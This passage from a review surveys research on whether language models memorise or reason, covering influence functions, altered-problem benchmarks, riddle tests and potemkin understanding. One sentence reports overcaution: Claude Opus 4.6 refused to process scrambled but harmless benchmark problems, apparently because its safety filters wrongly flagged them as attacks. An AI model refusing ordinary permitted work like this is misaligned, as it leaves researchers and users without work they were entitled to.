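A passage that falls below the threshold may still be memorised, because the test only limits how often unseen passages pass. For example, if OLMo 2 gave a 10-token ending a probability of 0.9, it would usually reproduce that ending, but the ending would fall short of the 0.95 threshold. A model may also have memorised a passage but not reproduce it when prompted with the opening words, much as Gick and Holyoak's students remembered the fortress story but mostly did not use it until they received a hint.

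If the model has seen some of the control text, the threshold will be too high and the test will miss real memorisation. If the controls are harder to predict than the training passages for reasons other than being unseen, the threshold will be too low and the test will produce false alarms. Sometimes no good control exists. For example, there are no new Sherlock Holmes stories by Arthur Conan Doyle, so a researcher would have to use other detective fiction and accept a looser comparison.

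Contaminated controls also matter in a dispute over whether extraction is evidence of memorisation. Some researchers, including Morris and colleagues, doubt that it is, because models can complete text that was not in their training data. Cooper and colleagues reply that this work did not remove near-copies of training text from the supposedly unseen passages. Even if the passages were truly unseen, the objection would apply mainly to extraction without controls, because controls show how much text a model can complete by prediction alone.

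### Doing without unseen passages

The prior-aware metric of Tiwari and colleagues compares the probability of an ending after its real beginning with its average probability after random beginnings, so it needs no unseen passages. An ending counts as memorised if its probability after the real beginning is above a minimum, such as 1% for a four-token name, and many times higher than the average. "Corsair Gold AX850", the model name of a computer power supply, was about 1,560 times as likely after its real beginning as after random ones, compared with about 3 times for "Leon Jaworski" after the words "special prosecutor".

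The metric can label a passage's ending as common even when the passage occurs only once in the training data. Among 1,000 such passages, about 40% of those the model could reproduce had endings labelled common. One likely reason is that the data contained similar passages.

A low score does not mean the model has learned a rule, since it must have stored Jaworski's name from somewhere. Tiwari and colleagues also set the cut-off using text they judged easy to predict, so the cut-off does not guarantee any particular false-positive rate.

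If the training data is secret, another option is to check whether a model still answers correctly after superficial changes to a problem. *Learned or Memorized?* used 19 benchmarks to test eight models that write or analyse computer code. The researchers made five increasingly altered versions of each problem by rewording the instructions or renaming the variables, without changing what the problem required. They measured memorisation by the largest fall in performance from one version to the next, assuming that memorised answers fail suddenly while general skills decline gradually.

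The model StarCoder scored about 0.8 on APPS, a set of programming problems, while most models scored below 0.4 on most code-writing benchmarks. This fits its developers' disclosure that its training data included APPS. But the data also included another benchmark, CodeContest, on which StarCoder scored clearly lower. A low score therefore doesn't show that a benchmark was absent from training.

The study's most surprising result was that the models scored low on two datasets long suspected of contamination. They scored only 0.2 to 0.4 on Defects4J, a collection of real software bugs, compared with 0.5 to 0.8 on other repair benchmarks, and below 0.1 on CVEFixes, a collection of repaired security flaws. The researchers suggest that the models may have generalised, but acknowledge that seeing many copies of an example could teach a model to tolerate small changes to it. A model that gave the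 same answer whatever the input would also score close to zero. High scores are ambiguous too, since a model may fail on the altered version because it never learned the skill properly.

### Counting the facts behind an answer

Looking for long matching passages is little help when the answer is a single word or number. "Canberra" is too short to identify as copied text, and it appears in a vast number of documents. In *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024) instead measured how closely a model's answers follow the statistics of its training data. They used Pythia, a family of models with up to 12 billion parameters, trained on the Pile, a public text collection of about 207 billion tokens.

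They collected pairs of related phrases, one from a question and one from its answer, or one from a sentence and one from its translation, and counted the documents in the Pile that contained both. Suppose 10,000 documents contain "capital of Australia" and 6,000 of them also contain "Canberra". The corpus probability of "Canberra" given "capital of Australia" is then 6,000/10,000 = 0.6. They compared these probabilities with the model's own across a whole test, using a rank correlation, which is 1 if the model ranks the pairs in the same order as the corpus and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. They call this correlation distributional memorisation.

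The correlation was strongest on TriviaQA, a set of factual trivia questions, where it exceeded 0.35 for some phrase lengths and rose with model size. On questions about more specialised knowledge, it exceeded 0.25 but fell as models grew. Wang and colleagues found no significant correlation on translation or on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Scores on all these tasks tended to improve when the Pile contained more related phrase pairs, at least for the larger models. Relevant training data therefore seemed to help with every task, but the models' probabilities clearly followed the counts only on the knowledge questions.

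The evidence of generalisation is better for translation than for mathematics. Larger models translated better and also produced more phrase pairs that never occur together in any document in the Pile, so they could not have copied these pairs from one place. On GSM8K, however, the Pythia models answered fewer than 5% of the problems correctly. Wang and colleagues define generalisation as the opposite of distributional memorisation, but a model that guesses at random also shows no correlation with the corpus. The mathematics result is therefore weak evidence of how a model reasons when it can solve the problems.

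A high correlation with training-data counts also has more than one explanation. The model may store common facts more reliably, or it may have learned which words tend to occur together. The correlation doesn't show whether particular documents contributed to an answer, so researchers need a method that links the two.

### How influence functions work

The direct method would be to remove a document, retrain the model and see how its answer changes, which is the comparison behind counterfactual memorisation. An influence function estimates the result without retraining. One common form of the influence of a document *d* on an answer *q* is

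*I*(*d*, *q*) = *g*_q · *H*⁻¹*g*_d

Here *g*_d lists, for each parameter, how much the model's error on the document would change if that parameter moved slightly. *g*_q is the same list for the answer. The influence is positive if parameter changes that help the model predict the document also help it predict the answer. *H* describes how sharply the error on the whole training set rises when the parameters move. Using its inverse gives less weight to parameters whose movement would raise that error sharply.

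Suppose a model has two parameters and an answer's list is (1, 1). Document A has the list (2, 0) and document B has (0, 2). Without *H*, each has an influence of 2. With *H*, if the overall error rises four times as sharply along the second parameter as along the first, B's influence falls to 2/4 = 0.5 while A's stays at 2.

For a model with 7 billion parameters, *H* would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so researchers approximate it. The formula also assumes that training has brought the error to a true minimum, which rarely happens with large models. Like counterfactual memorisation, the formula can miss a widely copied text.

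Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, checked whether influence functions find the training sentences that a model's answers depend on. They trained small language models with and without the sentences containing a particular grammatical construction or fact, and kept only the test questions that the model got right with those sentences and wrong without them. They then looked at the ten most influential sentences. For phrases such as "there are few cars", up to 86% of these sentences contained the construction. For reflexives, as in "the boy hurt himself", the figure was at most 30%. For facts, it was at most 35% with one set of training data and 26% with another.

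Some of the apparent misses may be real influences. In the models trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences for a fact mentioned only one of its two halves, such as Paris without France. Removing the sentences that supported the facts lowered accuracy on them only from 20.5% to 17.3%, so the models seem to have drawn on other text as well, or guessed from it.

Large groups of influential sentences are more dependable than the top ten. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, studied 15 grammatical patterns in small models trained on Wikipedia. For each pattern, they set aside the sentences that contained it, removed the 60,000 most influential of the rest (about 2.5% of the data), and retrained the model. Accuracy on the pattern fell by a median of about 12 percentage points more than when they removed similar random sentences, and it fell further for every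 pattern in all five models. Removing the sentences most influential for a different pattern had almost no effect. So the models had learned each pattern partly from sentences that did not contain it, which copying can't explain.

### Documents that show a procedure

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) used influence functions to compare factual recall with simple mathematics. The researchers studied two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as which mountain is the tallest, and 40 mathematical questions on two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line or a linear equation. The researchers then ranked 5 million documents from the training data by their influence on each answer.

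| Share of questions with the answer in the 500 most influential documents | 7 billion parameters | 35 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 55% | 30% |
| Mathematical questions | 7.4% | 0% |

The training data did contain some of the mathematical answers. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the researchers found documents that contained answers to steps of the working, but these documents were not among the 500 most influential.

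The influential documents for mathematics often showed how to do the calculation. One contained a JavaScript function that computed the slope between two points as (*y*₂ − *y*₁)/(*x*₂ − *x*₁). Documents that gave the method for slopes, in code or mathematical notation, were among the 100 most influential for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to the others, even though the numbers differed. Factual questions mostly had no such overlap. Nor did most of the control questions, which looked like the mathematical ones but needed no reasoning, so similar wording is unlikely to explain the pattern.

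The 5 million documents were only a sample of the training data, so the models might have relied on a few rare documents that the sample missed. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, which would support the opposite conclusion. They think this unlikely, because the sample did contain answers to some steps and these had little influence. They also looked only at the first stage of training and at some of each model's parameters.

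A model can also learn less than the full procedure from a document that demonstrates it. All the slope questions had the same form, so a model could answer them by putting new numbers into a memorised template. The results are good evidence that the models did not copy their answers on these tasks, but they do not show whether the models would switch methods when a similar-looking problem required it.

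## Tests that alter familiar problems

Researchers can test whether a model switches methods when it needs to by altering a problem it probably knows, so that a recalled answer or method would fail or lose its advantage. The test needs no access to the training data or the parameters, so it also works on commercial models. Researchers have altered school mathematics, logic puzzles, encyclopedia passages and medical exam questions.

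The usual measure is the familiarity gap, which is accuracy on familiar problems minus accuracy on altered problems of the same structure. If a model gets 90% of the familiar problems right and 75% of the altered ones, the gap is 15 percentage points. If both versions are equally hard for anyone who knows the rule behind them, the gap must come from the model having seen the familiar version or something like it.

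An altered problem may be harder than the original, which is the main weakness of these tests. Replacing 47 + 85 with 4,738 + 8,596 makes the sum less familiar, but it also doubles the number of columns in which a model that knows how to carry can make a mistake. The model's accuracy would fall even if it had never memorised a sum.

A small gap can also mislead, because each kind of change detects only some kinds of memorisation. Changing the numbers in a problem, for instance, exposes a model that has memorised the answer but not one that has memorised a solution template.

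### Adding in base nine

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) kept the procedure behind 11 familiar tasks but changed the conditions. In one task, models added two-digit numbers in base nine, where the digits run from 0 to 8. The sum 47 + 85 then comes to 143 instead of 132, because 7 + 5 makes one nine with 3 left over, and 4 + 8 + 1 makes one nine with 4 left over. A learner who understands carrying only has to carry at nine instead of ten. Other tasks used a version of the Python programming language that counts positions in a list from 1 instead of 0, or chess openings in which the knights and bishops had swapped places.

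GPT-4 and three other models of the time did consistently worse under the changed conditions, and on addition some fell from near-perfect accuracy to almost zero. The models still beat chance on most tasks. The researchers checked whether the models understood the new conditions, for example by asking which number follows another in base nine, and GPT-4 usually passed.

Some of the altered tasks may have been harder, since sums in base 9, for example, are slightly longer on average. But the study's best evidence that familiarity mattered is that all the models added better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11. Difficulty should have had the opposite effect, because base 16 needs six digits beyond the usual ten and base 11 needs only one.

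Wu and colleagues also found that as numbers grew from two to four digits, GPT-4's accuracy fell much more slowly in base ten than in other bases, which they attributed to memorised sums. But a table of all sums of two numbers up to 9,999 would have 100 million entries, so a well-practised procedure for base ten seems a likelier explanation. Wu and colleagues concluded that reasoning and reciting lie on a continuum, partly because the models that did best under the usual conditions mostly did best under the changed ones too. They didn't test people but expected them to cope with the new conditions given enough time.

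### New numbers and small kiwis

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 school mathematics questions from the GSM8K test into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was towards the high end of the range across the 50 altered sets. New numbers lowered accuracy more than new names did. For some models, including GPT-4o, accuracy barely fell overall.

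The researchers also stressed how much each model's score varied between altered sets, by more than 12 points for Gemma 2 9B. This variation is weaker evidence than it looks, because each set had only 100 questions. If a model has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly, independently of the others, its scores on such sets will have a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 points. The best and worst scores across 50 sets will typically differ by about 18 points by chance alone.

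The most widely quoted result came from adding an irrelevant detail to problems. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The intended answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Such details lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 94.9% to 63.0%, and some models lost far more. Most models improved little when shown eight worked examples of the same question without the extra detail. Mirzadeh and colleagues inferred that the models were matching patterns from their training data, in which numbers in a question usually matter.

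A rerun in March 2026 supports a different explanation, that many of the added details were not truly irrelevant. It tested GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. An AI model wrote new details because Apple, where most of the original researchers worked, had not released the originals. With all 945 usable details, the large drop reappeared. GPT-5.5 then reviewed the details and classified only 117 as truly irrelevant, such as a discount for buying 50 or more items when the customer buys fewer. On questions with these 117 details, accuracy fell by at most 2 points, which could be chance.

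So the models may have assumed, as a person might, that the five small kiwis were mentioned for a reason. But a model did the filtering, and it may have removed exactly the details that mislead models. A second model kept about three times as many details and the drop still disappeared, but only a test with people could show which details are ambiguous. In any case, the original result no longer holds for leading models.

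### Changes that defeat the usual method

A model can use a memorised template to solve a familiar problem with new names and numbers. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) therefore made changes in *MATH-Perturb* that stop the usual method from working. They took 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a collection from American school competitions, and had 12 PhD students write two new versions of each. One version had a simple change that left the original method intact, while the other had a hard change that altered just as little of the text but made that method fail. Both changes also altered the answer.

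In one original problem, three of ten people at a round table are chosen at random, and the task is to find the probability that the three sit next to each other. Of the 120 possible groups of three, 10 sit together, so the answer is 10/120 = 1/12. In the hard version, the three people give presentations in a set order, and the first and third presenters must both sit next to the second. Only 20 of the 720 ordered selections meet this condition, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes treated the new condition as equivalent to the old one and answered 1/12.

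The table gives the accuracy of five of the 18 models.

| Model | Original | Simple change | Hard change |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% |

The simple changes serve as a control. They lowered these models' scores by at most about 6 points, so unfamiliar text alone can't explain the much larger drops on the hard versions. The students deliberately wrote the hard versions to require more advanced mathematics, and that added difficulty can explain the larger drops. The scores therefore don't show how much of the drop came from memorisation.

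Huang and colleagues also examined problems where a model solved the original or the simple version but failed on the hard one. Many of these failures were ordinary slips or gaps in knowledge. In others, the model ignored the changed condition or applied the original technique without checking that it still fitted. They call this a new form of memorisation, in which the model has stored a technique instead of an answer. They attributed 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to it, but they read only 20 errors per model, so the true share for o1-mini could be between about 20% and 60%.

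Repeating the old answer was much less common. For 15 of the 18 models, it accounted for less than 10% of the errors on the hard versions, and the researchers found only one response that closely copied the response to the original problem.

Models that misapplied a technique could often solve the same problem on another attempt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got the seating problem right in 10 of 20 attempts. In another hard version, the task was to find the smallest whole number that satisfies an equation, instead of all of them as in the original. o1-mini gave the correct answer, 10, in 15 of 20 attempts. In the other five, it listed both 10 and 13, as if the question had not changed. The models could evidently follow the new problem, but the familiar one sometimes interfered. Allen and Brooks found the same kind of interference in people who knew a reliable rule.

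When the researchers put the original problem and its solution in the prompt, nearly all models did better on the simple versions. On the hard versions, this example helped the large commercial models solve many problems they had failed before, but it also made the interference worse, and they failed many problems they had previously solved. The two effects nearly cancelled out, and most models gained less than 5%.

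### Real and invented passages

In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) came closer to keeping difficulty equal by changing a passage's subject but not its structure. They wrote 12 questions about the introduction of each of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics, such as the Apollo programme and Toyota. They then turned the passages and questions into templates and generated ten fictitious versions of each, with invented people, places and organisations, and new numbers and dates.

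In one invented passage, the country of Velanthor gains its freedom in 1938, and Tarvien Molquesp forms its Sovereign Pact Stability Council in 1949. The model has to work out the number of years between the two events, which is 11. Rules keep each passage coherent, so that events stay in order, parts add up to totals and people have realistic lifespans. An AI model drafted the templates and questions, and 15 people checked them, correcting almost half of the questions and answers.

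The nine models were instructed to use only the passage. The last column of the table shows the share of each model's wrong answers about invented passages that repeated the real-world answer. It covers questions that require reasoning and have different answers in the real and invented passages.

| Model | Real passages | Invented passages | Familiarity gap (points) | Wrong answers that repeat the real one |
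|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.67% | 92.30% | 3.37 | 2.0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 93.67% | 90.28% | 3.38 | 1.3% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 91.75% | 88.80% | 2.95 | 1.2% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 90.75% | 87.65% | 3.10 | 2.2% |
| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | 89.08% | 86.34% | 2.74 | 2.3% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 87.25% | 85.91% | 1.34 | 1.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.25% | 76.88% | 1.37 | 3.2% |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 80.92% | 75.61% | 5.31 | 1.0% |
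| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 69.25% | 66.42% | 2.83 | 2.5% |

Even small gaps in accuracy can mean a large relative increase in errors. Claude Sonnet 4.6's error rate rose by 78%, from 4.33% on real passages to 7.70% on invented ones. The averages also combine different kinds of question. On reasoning questions whose answer changed, all nine models did significantly worse, by 6.5 to 8.1 points. The drops were largest, up to 15.7 points, on questions that required inference rather than calculation. On reasoning questions whose answer stayed the same, only three models did significantly worse. Results did not differ consistently on questions that the passage did not answer.

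Each pair of passages has the same sentences and calls for the same operations, so the gap is good evidence that familiar content helps. The wrong answers suggest that models do not get this help by skipping the passage and recalling a stored fact. If they did, their wrong answers about invented passages would often match the real-world answer, but only 1.0% to 3.2% did.

An invented name might fail to trigger recall of the stored fact, which would also keep this figure low. Tighidet and colleagues therefore ran a version that kept the real names and changed only the numbers and dates. The four models they tested still gave the remembered answer in only about 2% to 3% of their errors, so they were evidently using the passage.

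This does not rule out recall on the real passages, where a remembered answer is also correct and would raise accuracy without being detected. A model could read every passage and still use its memory to catch a mistake when the facts are true. The results therefore suggest only that the models don't answer from memory alone.

Part of the gap might also come from the invented names, which are probably harder to process and tell apart than famous ones. The names can't explain all of it, because changing only the numbers and dates still lowered Qwen3.5 35B-A3B's score by 4.45 points on questions whose answer stayed the same. For Olmo 3 7B Think, the researchers also found no clear relation between the gap for a passage and how often its names occurred in the training data.

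Passages that mixed real and invented details were slightly harder than fully invented ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell to 91.88% when 80% of the details were invented, then recovered to 92.30% when all were. Five of the other six models tested this way showed a similar pattern, perhaps because a half-changed passage contradicts training data about the real people and places that remain. But the recoveries were all under one percentage point and could be due to chance.

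Extra reasoning did not narrow the accuracy gap between real and invented passages, even when it raised accuracy on both. On reasoning questions, Olmo 3 7B Think, which writes out its working before it answers, beat the Instruct version by 15.0 points on real passages and 12.6 on invented ones, so its gap was wider. When GPT-OSS 20B's reasoning setting was raised from low to medium, its accuracy rose on both kinds of passage, but it fell again at the high setting. The gap was 3.10 points at low, 4.35 at medium and 4.36 at high, and the differences between settings are small enough to be chance. These results suggest that answering too hastily is not the only reason models do worse on invented passages.

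### Scrambled text and repeated answers

*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) scrambled the text of problems but kept their content the same. It applied 13 reversible changes to problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition for schools. One change reversed the word order, another wrote the text back and forth across a grid, and a third interleaved the letters of two problems. Where necessary, the prompt included instructions for recovering the original text.

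GPT-5.4 lost only 3% of its accuracy on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro 8%, while some models with downloadable weights lost around half. Leading models have therefore become much better at following unfamiliar conventions since 2023, when GPT-4 struggled with base nine. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, but mostly because it refused to process the scrambled prompts, so its score is not good evidence that it can't reason. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters wrongly flagged the prompts as attacks.

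The benchmark keeps the mathematics equally difficult but also requires unscrambling, and responses longer than 32,000 tokens counted as wrong. Extra work alone can lower accuracy. When the researchers gave models several ordinary problems in one prompt, every downloadable model did worse on the last problem than when given that problem alone.

High scores don't rule out memorisation either, because a model that unscrambles the text recovers the original problem and can then recall the published solution. The benchmark shows whether a model depends on the usual layout of a problem, but not whether it has stored the answer.

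Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, noticed that models sometimes answered school mathematics questions correctly without writing out any working. To test whether the models had calculated the answers internally or remembered them, the researchers took questions that a model had solved without written working in at least one of ten attempts. They either changed one number, so that the old answer should be wrong, or reworded the question and kept the answer.

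The table gives results for the largest model, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, in the languages with the most training data and some of those with the least.

| Test | Language | Without working | With working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number changed: old answer returned | English | 32% | 20% |
| Number changed: old answer returned | Swahili | 37% | 22% |
| Reworded: correct answer | English | 81% | 99% |
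| Reworded: correct answer | Swahili | 83% | 92% |

Rates near 30% aren't directly comparable with the much lower ones in *MemoReason*, because Liu and colleagues chose questions that the models were especially likely to have memorised, and their reported rates allow each model ten attempts. About 10% of the changed questions still had the old answer, so the rates are upper limits on recall. The drop when the model wrote out its working is more informative, because it suggests that working through a problem can override a remembered answer. The model's success on reworded questions shows that it didn't need the exact text, but it could still have been recalling a stored answer.

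### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

Researchers can also alter a problem by making it bigger. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave models four puzzles that could be made larger without changing the rules. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The models had to list every move, and the shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2^*n* − 1 moves, which is 127 for 7 disks and 1,023 for 10.

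Shojaee and colleagues compared models that write out long reasoning, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking mode on, with versions that don't. The ordinary versions did as well or better on small puzzles, while the reasoning versions did better on medium-sized ones. Beyond a certain size, both kinds failed completely. Close to that point, the reasoning models began to write less, although they were far below their limit of 64,000 tokens. Even when given the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi, they still failed at similar sizes, according to a summary by the Austin ML Journal Club (2025). The researchers concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities.

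*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply written mostly by Claude Opus according to its human author, attributed much of this to the test. It objected to limits on output, puzzles with no solution, and the use of solution length as a measure of difficulty.

The output limit matters only for the largest towers. If each move takes 10 tokens, 12 disks need about 41,000 tokens and 13 disks need about 82,000, which is over the limit. The models also failed on smaller towers, but they may have stopped because they expected the answer to be too long. *Not All AI Skeptics Think Alike* quotes a reply by Sean Goedecke, who found in his own tests that models decide early that hundreds of steps are too many and look for a shortcut. This would explain why they wrote less on bigger puzzles.

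Long solutions also make small error rates look like a sudden loss of ability. A model that knows the algorithm and gets each move right with 99.9% probability will complete 7 disks in 88% of attempts, 10 disks in 36% and 12 disks in under 2%. Barman and colleagues took a sudden collapse on longer sums as a sign that a model lacks the rule for addition. That inference is much weaker here, because each extra disk doubles the number of moves, whereas each extra digit adds only one column.

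The objection about unsolvable puzzles is correct. In the River Crossing puzzle, pairs of actors and agents must cross a river, and no actor may be with another pair's agent unless their own agent is present. In the study, the boat held three people whenever there were more than three pairs. The puzzle then has no solution for six or more pairs, so any model would have scored zero at those sizes.

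This still doesn't explain why models failed at River Crossing just beyond its simplest cases. Three pairs need only 11 crossings, far fewer moves than a medium-sized Tower of Hanoi. The reply's explanation would be that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty. Each move in the Tower of Hanoi follows from a fixed procedure, while River Crossing requires a search for moves that break no rule. But familiarity may also matter, because solutions to the Tower of Hanoi appear in many programming textbooks. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because it has no unfamiliar puzzle that is as easy as the Tower of Hanoi.

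*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* recommends accepting solutions in other forms, to separate understanding an algorithm from carrying it out. A short program that generates the moves would avoid both the output limit and the accumulation of errors. However, a model could recite the standard program from a textbook, and altered puzzles are supposed to rule out memorised answers.

### What a sound test needs

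The altered problems should be as hard as the originals. If that is impossible, researchers can make the same kind of change to problems the model has not trained on and measure how much accuracy falls there. *MATH-Perturb* allows this comparison because MATH has a training part and a held-out test part. MetaMath-13B, an older mathematics model, solved 32.3% of the original problems from the training part but only 7.3% after simple changes. On problems from the test part, its accuracy rose from 5.2% to 7.8%. Accuracy fell by 25 points only on the problems it had probably trained on, so greater difficulty can't explain the fall. For o1-mini, simple changes made little difference on either part.

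Human scores can also help check whether one set of problems is harder than another. Shojaee and colleagues mention that people scored higher on the 2025 AIME than on the 2024 one, while models scored lower. If the 2025 problems were no harder for people, the models' lower scores suggest that some of the 2024 problems were in their training data. None of the altered-problem studies described here tested people on its problems, although several assume that people would handle the changes easily.

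Each altered problem should also be paired with the original it was made from. An earlier benchmark of invented passages, CofCA, used different questions for the real and invented texts. As Tighidet and colleagues point out, a difference between the two sets of questions could account for the whole gap in performance. Pairing also lets researchers check whether a model's wrong answer to the altered problem is the right answer to the original. Using several altered versions of each original reduces the effect of an unlucky choice of numbers in any one version.

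Finally, the researcher has to examine the errors as well as count them. Refusals and answers cut off by a length limit need their own categories, since they provide little evidence of what a model has memorised. Changes to a problem are most useful when each likely mistake leads to a different answer. When asked for 47 + 85 in base nine, a model that answers 132 has added in base ten, while one that answers 133 has used the right base but failed to carry.

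## Tests given to both people and models

Many of the tests that developers run on language models began as exams for people, such as school tests and medical licensing questions. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked when a good score on such an exam shows that a model understands the subject. An exam covers only a tiny share of the possible questions about a concept, but they argue that it still works for people because people misunderstand concepts in a few predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku's lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will make the same mistake every time, so one well-chosen question can expose it.

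To make this precise, they treat an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that labels every possible example or definition *x* as valid (1) or invalid (0), with *f*_true as the correct interpretation. A keystone set is a smallest set of questions *S* for which the following holds for every interpretation *f* that a person might have:

if *f*(*x*) = *f*_true(*x*) for all *x* in *S*, then *f* = *f*_true

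A model might interpret a concept in a way that no person would, and so answer every question in *S* correctly while still having the wrong concept. The paper calls this potemkin understanding, after the sham villages that Grigory Potemkin is said to have built to impress Catherine the Great. On this argument, an exam for people is a valid test of models only if models misunderstand concepts in the ways people do.

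### Defining a concept and using it

Mancoridis and colleagues used definitions as their keystones, assuming that a person who can define a haiku understands what one is. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models then had to classify examples, generate new ones under set constraints, and edit examples so that they did or did not fit the concept. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The table shows how often they failed to use a concept they had defined correctly.

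| Task | Average failure rate | Best model | Worst model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | 27.5% | 23.5% | 33% |
| Generate | 40% | 23% | 62% |
| Edit | 40% | 29% | 52% |

The paper reports the classification average as 0.55 because it doubles the error rate on yes-or-no questions, so that random guessing scores 1. The table shows the error rate without the doubling.

In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that did not rhyme as required, and then correctly judged that they did not rhyme. To measure how common such contradictions were, the researchers had models produce an example or a non-example of a concept and then classify it in a separate conversation. The two answers conflicted in 32% of cases for GPT-4o, compared with about 1.5% for o3-mini, which reasons at length before answering.

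*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that students also memorise definitions they cannot apply, and that the researchers tested no people. (The critique also halves all three of the paper's failure rates, but the paper had doubled only the one for classification, so the critique's figure of 20% for generating and editing is too low.) The objection is serious because the paper's argument depends on what people would do. Gary Lupyan found in 2013 that people who could explain how to tell odd from even numbers still often took 798 for an odd number. By the paper's own standard, those people would have potemkin understanding of even numbers. The failure rates are good evidence that a correct definition from these models was a poor guide to whether they could use the concept, but without human scores they are weak evidence that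 people never fail in the same way.

### Later models

The models in that study date from 2024 and early 2025. In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) ran a similar test on newer models, using puzzles from ARC, François Chollet's collection of coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a change, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. Beger and colleagues also asked models to write the rule as a program, judge whether five pairs of grids followed it, invent a new pair, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from an "after" grid to a possible "before" grid.

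GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 84% to 89% of 400 public puzzles in the usual form. Across all five models tested, only 21% to 58% of puzzles were passed on all five extra tasks. Part of that drop is expected, since a model that passed each task 85% of the time, independently, would pass all five only 44% of the time. But the models also often contradicted a rule they had correctly written as a program. On 50 newly made puzzles, they passed all five tasks only 1% to 8% of the time. Only team members tried the new puzzles, to check that someone could solve them in the usual form, so nobody knows how people would do on the other tasks.

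Many of the failures did not recur when the researchers reran the test. GPT-5.4 passed all five tasks on 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but on only 146 in both. In each run, it failed about a fifth of the puzzles it had passed in the other, which looks more like unreliable use of a rule than lack of one.

Newer models seem to contradict themselves less often, at least on easy checks. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, tested ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 491 concepts. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the models averaged 0.89 when they had to recognise their own valid example of a concept, but only 0.60 when they had to check a list of examples they had written. Consistent answers can still be wrong, and on medical cases the more consistent models were also more likely to repeat mistakes that doctors had identified.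 Mancoridis and colleagues had expected people to have stable misconceptions like these, which a well-designed exam should be able to catch.

### Riddles without the trick

*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) tested people and models on the same problems. In a well-known riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. The answer is that Friday is his horse. In the altered version, he leaves on Monday, and the answer is that Monday comes three days after Friday. The researchers made 30 such pairs and gave them to nine models, ten times each, and to 100 adults, who each answered three original and three altered riddles.

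| | Genuine riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Models (average) | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

On altered riddles, 90.8% of the models' errors came from answering a straightforward question as if it had a trick. People tended to make the opposite mistake, and 57.6% of their errors on genuine riddles came from taking the question literally.

Memory explains at least part of the models' pattern. When given the first 40% of an original riddle, some models could continue it almost word for word, and the best model did so for 43% of the riddles. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and to fail on the altered version.

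Some altered riddles are odd questions. One asks how a boat full of people can have more than one person on board, which might make anyone suspect a trick. But people read the same words and mostly answered literally, so the wording can't explain the whole difference. A larger problem is that the researchers discarded answers from people who already knew a riddle, whereas the models had memorised many of them. The study does not show whether a person who remembers the horse called Friday would make the same mistake. The models also answered with extended reasoning switched off, but Gemini 3.1 Pro still usually switched to a literal answer when it should, and scored 91% overall.

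### Opening the second lock

People may also be better at carrying a structure over to a new setting. In the OpenLock task, a player has 30 attempts to find three ways to open a door using seven levers. Each attempt allows two lever moves and a try at the door. In one version, a single lever releases three others, any of which unlocks the door. In the other, any of three levers releases a fourth, which unlocks the door. The remaining levers do nothing.

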